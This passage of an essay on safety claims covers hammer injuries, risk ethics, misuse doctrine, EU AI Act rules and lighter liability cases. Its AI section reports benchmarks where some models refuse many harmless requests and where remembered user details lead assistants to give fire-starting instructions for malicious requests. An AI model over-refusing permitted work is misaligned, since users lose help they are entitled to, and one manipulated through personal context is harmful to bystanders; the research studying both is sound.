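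The injury rate depends heavily on the missing hours of use. An earlier example of a safety claim allowed one hospital visit per million hours of hammering. For 140,611 visits to meet that rate, Americans would have to use hand tools for about 140 billion hours a year, which is more than an hour a day for every person in the country. If the average is closer to ten hours a year per person, the rate is about 42 visits per million hours. If it is 100 hours, the rate is about four. The earlier claim would be easier to meet because it covered only broken bones and eye injuries among experienced adults. A rate for bystanders should use the time they spend within range of a tool instead of the hours of use.

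The count has other limits. It covers only emergency departments, and CPSC's *Death and Injury Report 2024* describes a separate model for estimating injuries treated elsewhere. An injury can also appear under up to three products, so someone who hits a thumb while driving a nail may count once under tools and again under nails. When CPSC (2026) announced a replacement system, due to take full effect by the beginning of 2027, it acknowledged that 14 states had no hospitals in the sample and that the old system was poor at finding rare hazards, which presumably include hammers that blind bystanders.

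### Who decides, who gains and who is exposed

A carpenter working alone decides to swing the hammer, gets the finished shelf and risks a bruised thumb. We usually let adults decide for themselves whether such a risk is worth taking. The decision is less straightforward when someone else could be hurt.

Hansson points out that people take risks, run them or impose them on others. It makes a moral difference whether I risk my own life or yours to make myself a fortune. Hansson's examples suggest asking of any risk who decides on it, who gains from it and who is exposed to it. In one example, a polluting factory makes a whole country richer, but the people nearby bear all the health risk and get only a small part of the money. The Singers' case falls somewhere in between, since Frederick made the decision, but both of them stood to gain a topaz and both were within range of the chip, which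 hit the one who had not decided.

The usual method of risk analysis ignores these differences because it adds up everyone's benefits and risks. Hansson's strongest counterexample is a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion after finishing the job, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 with the repair and 10 with the release, so someone who only adds up deaths must send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse, because sending him would be unfair and would infringe his rights.

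This case is hard for Hansson too, since nine more people would probably die. But it shows that a total can leave out something that matters, which is reason enough to list the people exposed.

Requiring consent from everyone a tool could hurt would stop nearly everything, though it would protect bystanders completely. As Hansson notes, anybody could veto my driving through their town, and I could veto their coal fire. Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and looks for conditions that override it. A rule that each person must gain more than they risk from each activity is still too strict, because a stranger's car journey does nothing for me. Hansson eventually proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage, as when drivers accept the risks of one another's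 driving.

Ordinary hammering passes this test fairly easily, because people who never pick up a hammer still live in houses built with one. An injury from a flying chip is harder to excuse if the hammer was marked "unbreakable", because bystanders gain nothing from the false label and it discourages them from moving away.

Consent is also of limited use when the person exposed is the user, because users may not know about the risk that injures them. Dunham agreed to the risk of hitting his thumb, but he could not see that the steel had hardened. Michael may have been happy to kneel beside the rock, but he had been told that the hammer would not break.

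### Should avoiding harm come first?

Suppose a new hammer design would prevent nearly all the chips that blind people but would cost buyers $30 million a year, and analysts value the injuries it would prevent at $20 million. Should hammer makers adopt it?

They should not, on the view that only total costs and benefits count, because society would lose $10 million a year that people could have spent on something they wanted more. Defenders of this view agree that losing an eye is terrible, but they include it in the $20 million, at whatever price the analysts think right. They say that spending more than that is a waste, and that if the result is unfair to some people, the tax system can redistribute the gains.

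The legal scholar Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, accepts that extra precaution is irrational on those terms but rejects them. Serious injury damages abilities that people need for almost anything they might want to do, and few benefits are useful for so many purposes. In Keating's example, extraordinary hand-eye coordination is indispensable to an elite tennis player and largely wasted on a law professor. Losing an eye would be bad for both. Keating concludes that avoiding serious harm should take priority over providing ordinary benefits, especially when some people profit from a risk that devastates others.

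American law contains both views. Keating describes three standards, which would treat the new hammer differently:

- Under a cost-justified standard, makers stop when further precautions cost more than they save. They would not adopt the design.
- Under a feasibility standard, they reduce a significant risk as far as they can without endangering the long-term health of the industry. If $30 million would not do that, they would adopt it.
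- Under a safe-level standard, they continue until no significant risk of devastating injury remains, whatever the cost. They would adopt the design, and might have to do more.

The second and third standards apply only to significant risks. If flying chips blind people rarely enough, neither standard requires the new hammer. Neither requires a ban on hammers because they bruise thumbs.

Keating's argument is persuasive when the choice is between saving one person's eye and making hammers slightly cheaper for everybody else. It helps less when both options cause serious harm. The more expensive hammer might lead poorer buyers to keep using cracked ones, or the extra $10 million might have bought smoke alarms that save lives. In such cases, a rule that puts avoiding harm first isn't enough to decide which harm to avoid, so somebody has to compare the numbers after all. They can still ask who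 would bear each harm and whether that person had any say.

### One answer, two people

An AI system's answer can be harmless to one reader and seriously dangerous to another, depending on their circumstances. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking how much of a sleeping drug would be dangerous. The answer may satisfy one person's curiosity but worsen another's suicidal thoughts.

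The U-SafeBench benchmark tests whether models take the user's circumstances into account. It has 157 user profiles, each giving a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,507 instructions that would be acceptable from most people but risky from a person with the matching profile. For instance, a pregnant user asks a shopping agent to buy beer. The benchmark also includes 429 harmless pairings, in which someone such as a healthy adult with no criminal record makes the same sort of request. The model sees the profile along with the request. Its safety score is the share of risky requests it refuses, and its helpfulness score is the share of harmless ones it fulfils.

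Across 18 models, the average safety score was 18.6% and the average helpfulness score 81.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on safety, with 63.8%, but it refused about three in ten of the harmless requests. GPT-4o mini fulfilled 92% of the harmless requests and refused only 7% of the risky ones. Models averaged 10.3% on protecting users' physical health and 42.7% on refusing to help with possible crimes. When the researchers had each model list what it should avoid for the particular user before answering, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose to 83.5% without loss of helpfulness. The average for the 15 general models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

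These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The scoring is a more lasting problem because it counts only refusal as safe. In one of the risky requests, a person with depression asks for the ingredients for a margarita. Alcohol may well make the depression worse, but an adult who buys a drink accepts a risk for a benefit, as the carpenter does. In another, a person with an arson conviction asks how to start a fire quickly. That request mostly endangers bystanders, and the user's consent is irrelevant. A single refusal score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

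*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scored the quality of answers instead of counting refusals. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven areas of life such as health, money and relationships. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. In each scenario a person asks for help, for example about whether to leave a partner of five years. Up to ten facts describe the person, including age, job, emotional state and any history of self-harm. Six models answered with and without these facts. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and was given the facts even when the answering model was not. Its ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 350.

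The average score rose from 2.8 without the facts about the user to 4.0 with them. Part of this rise was close to guaranteed, because a third of the score measures how well the answer fits the user's situation, and a model without those facts can hardly do well on that part. Another third measures empathy. The result is therefore good evidence that models give more suitable answers when they have facts about the user, but weaker evidence that those answers prevent injuries.

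In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) compared how safe the same answers were for different people. They collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in response to questions that anyone might ask. An AI judge rated each answer's safety on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a particular person described in a profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote the profiles, which covered three levels of vulnerability. Ratings fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable people, but stayed at 5 or rose towards 6 for the least vulnerable.

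Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts, and the judge may rate any advice lower when told that the person receiving it is ill, isolated and in debt. The exact size of the drop therefore means little. But the pattern was the same for all three models and both subjects, and general advice on debt is unlikely to suit a person with savings and a person facing eviction equally well.

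### What the system has to know

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could solve the problem by explaining their situation, adding one, three or five personal facts to each question. For the most vulnerable people, scores rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. The facts that professionals considered most relevant helped no more than those users said they would mention, mainly because the two lists were nearly the same.

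Real users may mention fewer than five. Wu and colleagues searched Reddit for people who had given at least seven of their ten facts, and only 0.4% of the profiles qualified, even though these people were asking strangers for help. Their remedy, a program called RAISE, asks the user for the most useful facts before answering. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%.

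Asking users about themselves is difficult because the most useful facts are often the most private. A hardware shop that asked customers about their history of self-harm before selling them a hammer would drive them away. People may tell a chatbot more, but the company then holds records that could hurt them if the records leaked or if an employer or insurer obtained them. U-SafeBench avoids this difficulty by assuming that the model already has the user's profile. In and colleagues suggest that a system could infer the profile from earlier conversations. Users then wouldn't have to answer questions, but they might never find out what the system had inferred about them, or that it was wrong.

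The alternative is to write every answer for the most vulnerable reader. American law takes a similar approach to pesticides, requiring reasonable certainty that residues on food will harm nobody and adding a margin for infants and children. Adults lose little by eating food that is clean enough for a baby, but they may lose a good deal if they cannot find out which dose of a medicine is dangerous. For some questions, a developer can easily protect vulnerable readers by putting a warning and a crisis line in everyone's answer. For others, such as whether to take on a mortgage, there may be no useful answer that suits everybody.

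Some researchers want to adjust safeguards to each person. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a filter for AI agents that bases its criteria on the user's profile and current state, and checks for signs of risk throughout a conversation. Such a filter could block the beer order for the pregnant user but allow it for her neighbour.

Information about the user can also make a system less safe for other people. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports tests of five kinds of assistant with memory, running on five language models, in which harmless memories made some harmful requests look acceptable. In one example, the assistant remembers that the user goes hiking, so it mistakes a malicious request about fire for a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. An assistant with no memory of the user refuses. The remembered information doesn't cover other people the fire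 could hurt.

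## Deciding which uses count: proper use, misuse and foreseeable misuse

Estwing lost the case over Michael Singer's eye partly because nobody could show that the company had told buyers what its hammer was not for. Vaughan & Bushnell, which made the hammer that injured Benjamin Dunham, by contrast restricts its nail hammers to common unhardened nails in an undated product sheet, *Lifetime Warranty*, which says that "any other application is considered misuse." By that definition, knocking in a tent peg, tapping two boards into line and prising open a crate are all misuse, so most people who own a hammer have probably misused it.

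The sentence comes from a policy on repairs and replacements. Despite its heading, the sheet offers no written warranty. A company that replaces tools at its own discretion can attach whatever conditions it likes. Vaughan & Bushnell also won't replace a hickory handle that breaks because the user missed the nail and hit the handle on the work.

A safety claim has to name the uses it covers. If makers could decide which uses count just by announcing them, they could make any tool count as safe by leaving out the dangerous ones. For example, a ladder would count as safe if its maker declared that climbing it was misuse.

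### The maker's plan

The philosophers Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, give makers a good deal of authority over what counts as proper use. They argue that designers mainly produce plans, and produce objects only because the plans need them. A use plan is a series of actions for reaching a goal, at least one of which involves handling the tool. The plan for a blow-dryer is to plug it in, switch it on, rub wet hair while moving the warm air over it, switch the dryer off and put it away.

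On this account, a designer starts from a goal that users have, such as dry hair, works out a plan for reaching it, describes any new object the plan requires, and communicates the plan to the users. The last step is essential because users often need more than the object and a statement of its function. For example, a new crew could not run a nuclear power station knowing only that it produces electricity.

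Designers communicate their plans through manuals, advertisements, training and the shape of the object. We have learned that buttons are for pushing and handles for holding. Features like these are called use cues. The claw of a hammer, for example, is a cue for levering.

Proper use means following the designer's plan, which is not the same as using the tool rationally. When one of the two philosophers soothed a baby with the monotonous noise of a blow-dryer, the use was improper but rational, because it worked. Using a blow-dryer in the shower is neither proper nor rational. A use can also be proper but irrational if the designer's plan is bad, and users can only hope that it isn't.

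Vermaas and Houkes suggest that the clause excluding "improper" use from a warranty applies primarily to use that is both improper and irrational. By that test, Vaughan & Bushnell's sentence is much too broad, because it is rational to knock in a tent peg with a hammer. Makers' authority to decide what they designed a tool for doesn't extend to deciding what it is reasonable to do with it.

### The users' say

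Scheele (2006) argues in *Social Norms in Artefact Use* that users also have some authority over proper use. Philosophers use "proper function" to mean what a tool is for. Scheele accepts that the designer usually settles this, but if everybody used the tool in some other way, that use would soon become its proper function. On this view, even the designer's authority depends on other people granting it. Two communities can therefore give identical objects different proper functions.

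People often stand on chairs, but that doesn't make standing a chair's proper function. Scheele distinguishes proper uses from merely common ones by what happens when something goes wrong. A driver whose car won't start can blame the manufacturer, or the mechanic who repaired it last week. Someone who falls while standing on a swivel chair can blame only themselves. Proper use belongs to an institution, which Scheele defines as a stable pattern of action that society enforces, and people who follow the pattern acquire rights against the maker.

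Improvisers have no such rights, and they bear the consequences themselves if their use fails. Scheele doesn't think they do anything wrong, though, and notes that people often admire a creative use.

Scheele qualifies the rule in two footnotes. If a chair can no longer hold a person standing on it, it probably can't hold one sitting on it either, so the person who fell may have a complaint. A driver who crashes a sound car can't necessarily blame the manufacturer, even though cars are made for driving.

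The two accounts have since become more similar. In *Produced to Use* (2009), Houkes and Vermaas describe proper use as carrying out a plan that has become socially institutionalised, typically because recognised designers made it. Their example of aspirin fits either account. People take a high dose for a headache or a low daily dose to prevent blood clots, and both are now proper uses. The accounts still differ when nearly all users use a tool differently from how its designer says to use it. In those cases I think Scheele is right, because it would be strange to insist that a whole trade is wrong about what its own tools are for.

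Scheele's account is harder to use for deciding who should pay for an accident. On this account, a use is proper because users may blame the maker when it goes wrong, so we can't find out whether they may blame the maker by asking whether the use is proper. This circularity causes little trouble for an old tool, because shops, trades and courts have settled habits that anyone can look up, but a new tool has no such habits.

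### Prising, tapping and holding down paper

Some people prise floorboards apart with a claw hammer. The claw's shape suggests levering, but Vaughan & Bushnell's plan for using it covers only nails. On Vermaas and Houkes's account, this use is improper, though usually rational. On Scheele's account, whether it is proper depends on what carpenters expect. If most of them would return a hammer whose claw snapped on a floorboard and expect a new one, prising has become part of what a claw hammer is for.

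The accounts differ more sharply over Dunham's steel pin. The sheet rules out hitting hardened steel, but the jury could conclude that Dunham's neighbours would not have found his use of the hammer extraordinary. Scheele can say that the hammer had a wider function among farmers than among carpenters. That is close to how the jury treated it, but it is awkward for a company that sells the same hammer to both groups.

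Scheele's rule needs a limit, because an improper use shifts the blame away from the manufacturer only if it helped to cause the harm. The rule works for a hammer used as a paperweight. Nobody plans for a hammer to be used that way, and nobody complains to the maker if the papers blow away. But Scheele also mentions using a mobile phone as a paperweight. If the phone's battery catches fire while it is holding down papers, the owner can fairly blame the manufacturer despite the improper use, because the phone would also have caught fire if it had just been lying on the desk. The two sides in Dunham's case argued about hardness figures for this reason, since the companies had to show that the pin was to blame and not the hammer.

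### Mistake, improvisation, recklessness and malice

Even when a use is clearly misuse, the right response depends on why the person did it. Vermaas and Houkes distinguish users who misunderstand the designer's plan from users who understand it and ignore it. Designers can help people who misunderstand by communicating better, such as by labelling doors "push" and "pull". Better labels won't stop people who deliberately leave open a door that should stay shut, so designers fit a mechanical closer.

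But people ignore plans for very different reasons, and it is useful to divide misuse into mistake, improvisation, recklessness and malice.

A carpenter may mistake a hardened masonry nail for an ordinary one and hit it with a claw hammer. The carpenter wants to do what the maker intended, so a clear label or a nail that looks different will probably help.

The camper with the tent peg is improvising in good faith. Blocking such uses would take away something valuable, so it is often best to leave improvisers alone or make the tool strong enough to cope. They mainly need to know about dangers that the maker has discovered and they haven't. A warning that a hammer may chip when it hits hard steel, and that the chip may blind them, tells them this, while a statement that any unintended use is misuse doesn't.

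Reckless users know about the danger and go ahead anyway. The Johner Institute, a medical-device consultancy, gives the example of a hospital technician who disables the safety alarms on a respirator because they are distracting. Another warning would be useless, since the technician knows what the alarms are for. The hospital could discipline the technician, or the manufacturer could make the alarms impossible to switch off. The manufacturer could also look into why the alarms go off so often, because users are sometimes reckless when a design irritates them.

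Malicious users intend to cause harm, and a warning may even help them by showing which uses are most dangerous. Nobody can make a hammer that drives nails but can't be used to hurt people, so for hammers we rely on criminal law. With some other tools, sellers can check who is buying or watch for signs of an attack.

The same act can fall under more than one of these headings, depending on what the user knows. Someone who hits hardened steel with a claw hammer is making a mistake if nobody has told them the metal can chip, but is being reckless if they have read the warning. A warning prevents some accidents, but it also makes it harder for people who are still injured to blame the maker, which gives makers a reason besides safety to print one.

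### The hammer that somebody else had misused

Robert Chappuis, the Louisiana worker with the chipped hammer, was using it as its label instructed. The label, which was damaged by the time of the accident, restricted the hammer to common nails and warned that the face might chip against harder objects. According to the Supreme Court of Louisiana's *Chappuis v. Sears Roebuck & Co* (1978), Chappuis was about three weeks into a summer job and was nailing two pine boards together with common nails when the steel hit his eye. The hammer, which Vaughan & Bushnell had made for Sears, came from his employer's truck.

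An earlier user must have struck something hard with the edge of the hammer's face. Experts found seven chipped places around that edge, and a hammer in good condition does not chip on common nails.

Once a hammer has chipped, though, it may chip again even on a common nail. Vaughan & Bushnell knew this, and all the experts agreed that people should throw chipped hammers away. In 1973, after the company had made this hammer, a trade association printed a few thousand booklets with that advice. The company was making about two million such hammers a year, and their labels did not include the advice.

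The lower appeal court thought the jury could side with the companies because the hammer "had been misused prior to the accident". Justice Dixon, who wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, focused on Chappuis's own use, which was clearly normal. The duty to warn arose because the maker knew of a danger that users could not be expected to know about. Dixon drafted the missing warning, "discard this hammer if it becomes chipped". The companies seemed to have little to lose by printing it, since Sears already took back damaged hammers, including ones that customers had abused. If Chappuis had known of the danger and used the hammer anyway, he would have recovered nothing.

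The opinion's assumption that the warning would have worked is doubtful. Chappuis might never have read an extra line on a damaged label. He, his employer and the man he worked with also didn't know that the hammer was chipped, so the advice would have helped only if one of them had looked at its face. Dixon answered that with two million labels a year, the knowledge would have spread among shop clerks, builders and other tradesmen. On this view, a warning can protect people who never read it by changing what a whole trade knows. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it.

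The case also shows why a maker can't ignore misuse even if its safety claim covers only proper use. Tools pass from one person to another, and someone who misuses a tool can make it dangerous for the next person, even if that person uses it properly.

### What the standards and laws say

*Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, is a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards. It defines intended use as "use in accordance with information provided with a product or system" or, where the supplier provides no information, use "by generally understood patterns of usage". It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "in a way not intended by the supplier" that can "result from readily predictable human behaviour". According to a note in the guide, such behaviour includes that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

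A product's intended use is what the maker says it is for or, if the maker doesn't say, how people usually use it. Vaughan & Bushnell's sheet therefore settles the intended use of its hammers, but not which uses count when judging safety, because Guide 51 also calls for an assessment of foreseeable misuse. It is easy to predict that someone will use a hammer to prise open a crate. A maker that excludes this from the intended uses still has to treat it as a foreseeable misuse and reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

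*Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, mentions a category between proper use and misuse. It calls this "other expected use", meaning uses that the maker's information doesn't cover but that nobody could regard as misuse. The tent peg example probably belongs in this category.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation (2023) defines a safe product as one that, "under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", presents no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with its use. Those risks must be acceptable and consistent with a high level of consumer protection. The definition does not use the word "misuse". The conditions of use include "the actual duration of use", which matters for steel that hardens with age.

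Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

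To compare the three, imagine a handheld scanner with an AI camera that names garden plants. According to its instructions, it is not for deciding what is safe to eat. A buyer points it at a wild mushroom, reads the name of an edible species and is poisoned.

Under Guide 51 this is misuse, but obviously foreseeable misuse, so the maker should have assessed it. The poisoning probably happened in reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, so under the product safety regulation the scanner is unsafe unless the risk was as low as the regulation requires. This is open to some argument, because CEN and CENELEC say that "reasonably foreseeable use" includes foreseeable misuse in some fields and not in others. According to Guide 51, people concerned with consumer safety increasingly use the term to cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

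Under the AI Act, whether using a plant scanner to identify food counts as misuse depends on the packaging. If the box shows a basket of chanterelles, identifying food is arguably part of the intended purpose, regardless of the instructions. If the box shows only roses, identifying food is foreseeable misuse. Even then, the Act may require little of the maker, because its duties to plan for foreseeable misuse fall mainly on makers of high-risk systems, and a plant scanner is probably not one.

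The definitions are less clear about malice. Guide 51's wording seems to cover attacking someone with a hammer, since hundreds of people a year kill somebody with a blunt object and such attacks therefore look like "readily predictable human behaviour". A note to a related definition published by the Institute for Standardization of Serbia says that foreseeable misuse can be intentional. CEN and CENELEC exclude such attacks by limiting foreseeable misuse to lawful use in good faith. They call unlawful or bad-faith use abuse, and say that makers need not consider it except in some areas, such as security.

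Ignoring abuse is sensible for hammers, but the category includes both use that the maker could not have anticipated and use that the user knows to be unlawful. Makers can't plan for what they can't foresee, but crime is often easy to foresee, so ignoring it needs a different justification. Perhaps the maker can do nothing about it, or the police can do more, but neither is always true of software.

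### A tool for almost anything

All three definitions assume that a product has a limited set of normal uses. Houkes and Vermaas noticed in 2009 that this assumption was hard to apply to mobile phones and electronic organisers, which seemed to them to have "many determinate use plans, or none clearly". A chatbot is a more extreme case because the main cue to its use is an empty box where people can type anything.

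If a chatbot is meant for whatever its users need, almost no use of it counts as misuse. Requiring the developer to make every intended use safe would then set a standard no developer could meet. Treating the developer as having intended no particular use would make users answerable for whatever they choose to do, but it would also excuse developers more readily the more broadly they sold their products.

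The AI Act deals with this by regulating models and systems separately. A general-purpose model is the trained component, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, and a system is the product that people use, such as ChatGPT. The duties on models do not depend on their purpose. According to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, developers must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which depends mainly on how capable it is, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk.

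For systems, the intended purpose still matters a great deal, because the provider has many more duties if the system is intended for a use the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment or deciding who gets credit. Somebody therefore has to say what a general-purpose system is intended for.

### What a usage policy can exclude

AI companies try to define the boundary between proper use and misuse in their usage policies. These typically permit nearly everything except listed uses, such as building weapons or defrauding people, whereas a hammer maker can permit one use and forbid the rest. Honest users can learn from the policy what is forbidden, and the company can cite it when closing the accounts of dishonest ones. The policy can also support a defence in court, and OpenAI has already argued misuse in litigation over ChatGPT.

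The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would give such policies limited weight. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot for every kind of office work, but its terms forbid using it to choose between job applicants. Under the draft, recruitment would still be part of the chatbot's intended purpose if the company's examples and general presentation promote that use. An exclusion has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the company's materials. If a company presents its system as broadly applicable and sets no consistent limits, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

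The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It thinks the presumption may be hard to rebut, because many providers explicitly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

The draft makes the line between intended use and misuse depend heavily on advertising. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) points out that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. But when a provider sets no limits on use, a use's being foreseeable helps to make it an intended one. A recruiter who ranks CVs may therefore be misusing one chatbot but using another as intended, even if the programs are identical.

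Makers communicate a use plan partly through advertising, and it seems fair that a company that attracts customers by promising a tool for everything should not disown the uses it profits from. But under this rule, cautious companies may forbid useful applications everywhere, or have to meet the requirements for recruitment software with a product that most people use to write emails.

In one situation, a clear statement does release the maker. A firm that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool takes over the provider's duties for it. This fits Vermaas and Houkes's view that anyone who develops a new plan for an existing object and communicates it to others is a designer. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the original provider must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that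 its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

The same regulation contains a ban that providers will not be able to comply with through a usage policy alone. It covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. A provider breaks the law if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it. Providers have to take foreseeable misuse into account, including foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards. Most people who make such attempts are acting in bad faith, so here the law does require makers to plan for malicious use.

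It can ask this because many AI companies can watch their tool in use, which no hammer maker can do. The regulation's preamble lists tracking and reporting misuse as a possible measure for providers that keep control of a system, for instance by running it through a website. It also lists usage restrictions, filters and training the model to refuse. A company that forbids a use and could detect it, but never looks, has done less to exclude it than its policy suggests. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download is closer to Vaughan & Bushnell's position, and the preamble allows for that difference when a provider has to correct misuse.

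### The rules in December 2026

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives most of the dates these duties take effect. The date for older models comes from Mondaq, and the date for the new ban comes from Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models must meet the duties on documentation, copyright and training content | 2 August 2025 |
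| The Commission can fine those developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 must comply | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit decisions | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI safety components in products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

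The July amendments postponed the start of the high-risk duties, previously set for August 2026 and August 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The guidelines on intended purpose are also unfinished. The Commission's consultation on them ran until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November. Even the final version will not bind the courts. A company deciding today whether to advertise its chatbot to recruiters has about a year before the high-risk duties apply, and no final guidance on whether its usage policy would exempt it from them.

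## Deciding which users count: intended users and the people who will in fact use it

A maker can narrow a safety claim by naming users as well as uses. An intended user is someone the maker designed the tool for, and a foreseeable user is anyone the maker should expect to use it, intended or not. For most tools the two groups overlap so much that nobody needs to separate them. Cigarette lighters are a clear exception, because makers design them for adults but know that small children get hold of them.

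### The lighter on top of the refrigerator

Robyn Williams kept her purse on top of the refrigerator in the Pennsylvania apartment where she lived with her three children. On the night of 30 November 1993, her son Jerome, aged two years and four months, pulled up a chair, got the purse down and took out a disposable Cricket lighter. His brother Neil, who was five, saw him with it and tried to wake their mother. Jerome lit the lighter on his second attempt, and the bed linen caught fire. Neil tried again to wake her, then went to a window and screamed until a neighbour rescued him. Robyn, Jerome and the third child, Alphonso, died.

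The lighter had worked as its makers intended. It had no child-resistant mechanism, and no federal rule required one when it was made in 1990. Gwendolyn Phillips, who represented Neil and the estates of the dead, sued the manufacturers and distributors for leaving the mechanism out. She claimed strict liability, as Dunham had over his hammer, and negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

The trial judge dismissed both claims. Pennsylvania law required a product to be safe for its intended use, and the judge reasoned that a two-year-old was not an intended user, so the child's use could not be an intended use.

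An appeal court reversed that decision. Hester (2001), in *Phillips Ex Rel. Williams v. Cricket Lighters*, argued that who uses a product and how they use it are different questions. Jerome should not have had the lighter, but he used it for its intended purpose, making a flame. The rule Pennsylvania had adopted protects the "ultimate user or consumer", and its official commentary includes the buyer's family and even guests at the buyer's table. Hester added that if makers could choose which users counted, they could choose to count only the purchaser.

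The makers' best precedent concerned a boy who put his hand into the discharge tube of a farm trailer and was injured by the blades inside. He lost his case because the trailer was industrial machinery for trained workers, and a child had no reason to go near it. Hester thought this reasoning helped the Williams family, because lighters are used in households everywhere and children are likely to come across them. A parent can also try to keep a lighter away from a child and fail, as Robyn did when she kept hers in a purse on the refrigerator.

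Hester then weighed the lighter's risks against its usefulness. According to the family's expert, the engineer John Geremia, fires started by children playing with lighters killed about 120 people a year between 1980 and 1985. The fires cost $300 million to $375 million a year, or 60 to 75 cents for every lighter sold. Geremia thought makers could have added a child-resistant mechanism for a nominal sum years before 1990.

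### Safe for adults, but perhaps carelessly designed

The makers then appealed to the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, which threw out the strict liability claim but let the negligence claim go to a jury (*Phillips v. Cricket Lighters*, 2003).

On strict liability, Chief Justice Cappy's lead opinion started from a case in which electricity arced from a capacitor and injured an electrician. He complained that the capacitor carried no warning about live wires, but he lost because only qualified electricians were supposed to touch it, and they already knew the danger. Cappy saw no reason to treat a missing safety device differently from a missing warning. In both cases, the product had to be safe only for its intended user. This did not bring back the old requirement of a contract with the seller, which Hester had feared, because an adult who borrows a lighter is an intended user too.

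Phillips had proposed asking instead whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen that the person would use the product. Cappy admitted that this test had "some visceral appeal" but thought it belonged to negligence, because it judges the maker's foresight, whereas strict liability judges the product itself.

For negligence the court had to ask precisely that, and it weighed five things:

- The makers clearly had a relationship with Robyn, who had bought the lighter. Their relationship with her children was less certain.
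- A lighter is useful, but nothing in the evidence suggested that it is more useful without a child-resistant mechanism.
- The risk was serious and the makers could foresee it.
- The mechanism would cost little.
- The public has a strong interest in fewer such fires.

That was enough for a jury to consider whether the makers had been careless. The ruling did not decide that they had been.

A federal court had predicted this result eleven years earlier, in a case about another Pennsylvania family. In 1985, three-year-old Kenneth Hempstead took his stepfather's BIC lighter and set fire to the bedding of his eleven-month-old half-brother, Zachary, who was seriously injured. Rosenn (1992), in *Griggs v. Bic Corporation*, described strict liability and negligence as a trade-off. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was at fault under strict liability, but the product has to be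 safe only for its intended users. Negligence requires proof of fault, but the maker must also consider unintended users.

So a lighter could be free of defects and its maker could still be negligent in designing it. The lighter may be safe in the hands of adults, but a maker taking reasonable care would have thought about everyone likely to pick it up. A safety claim limited to intended users can therefore be accurate and still leave out the people most likely to die.

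Three of the six justices who heard the Phillips case agreed with the result but disliked the reasoning. Justice Saylor wrote for them that in design cases nobody can really judge the product without judging the maker, since the maker chose the design. Saylor quoted two legal scholars who compared trying to separate the two to a professor calling a student's essay awful while insisting that this is no comment on the student's writing. I find this convincing, because a manufacturer that leaves a mechanism out of every lighter has chosen to do so, whereas a bad batch can be an accident.

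### Every knife and blender

In *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters*, Justice Newman agreed that the strict liability claim should fail but would have dismissed the negligence claim as well. In Newman's view, the makers had a duty to sell a lighter that did not explode, leak or get unreasonably hot, and they had done so. Newman pointed out that nobody requires child-safe knives or child locks on drills and electric saws. If lighter makers were negligent, the maker of almost any household tool could be too, because so many are safe with adults but dangerous with unsupervised children. Newman held that parents have to keep such things away from their children and "cannot blame others for our own lack of attention" when they fail.

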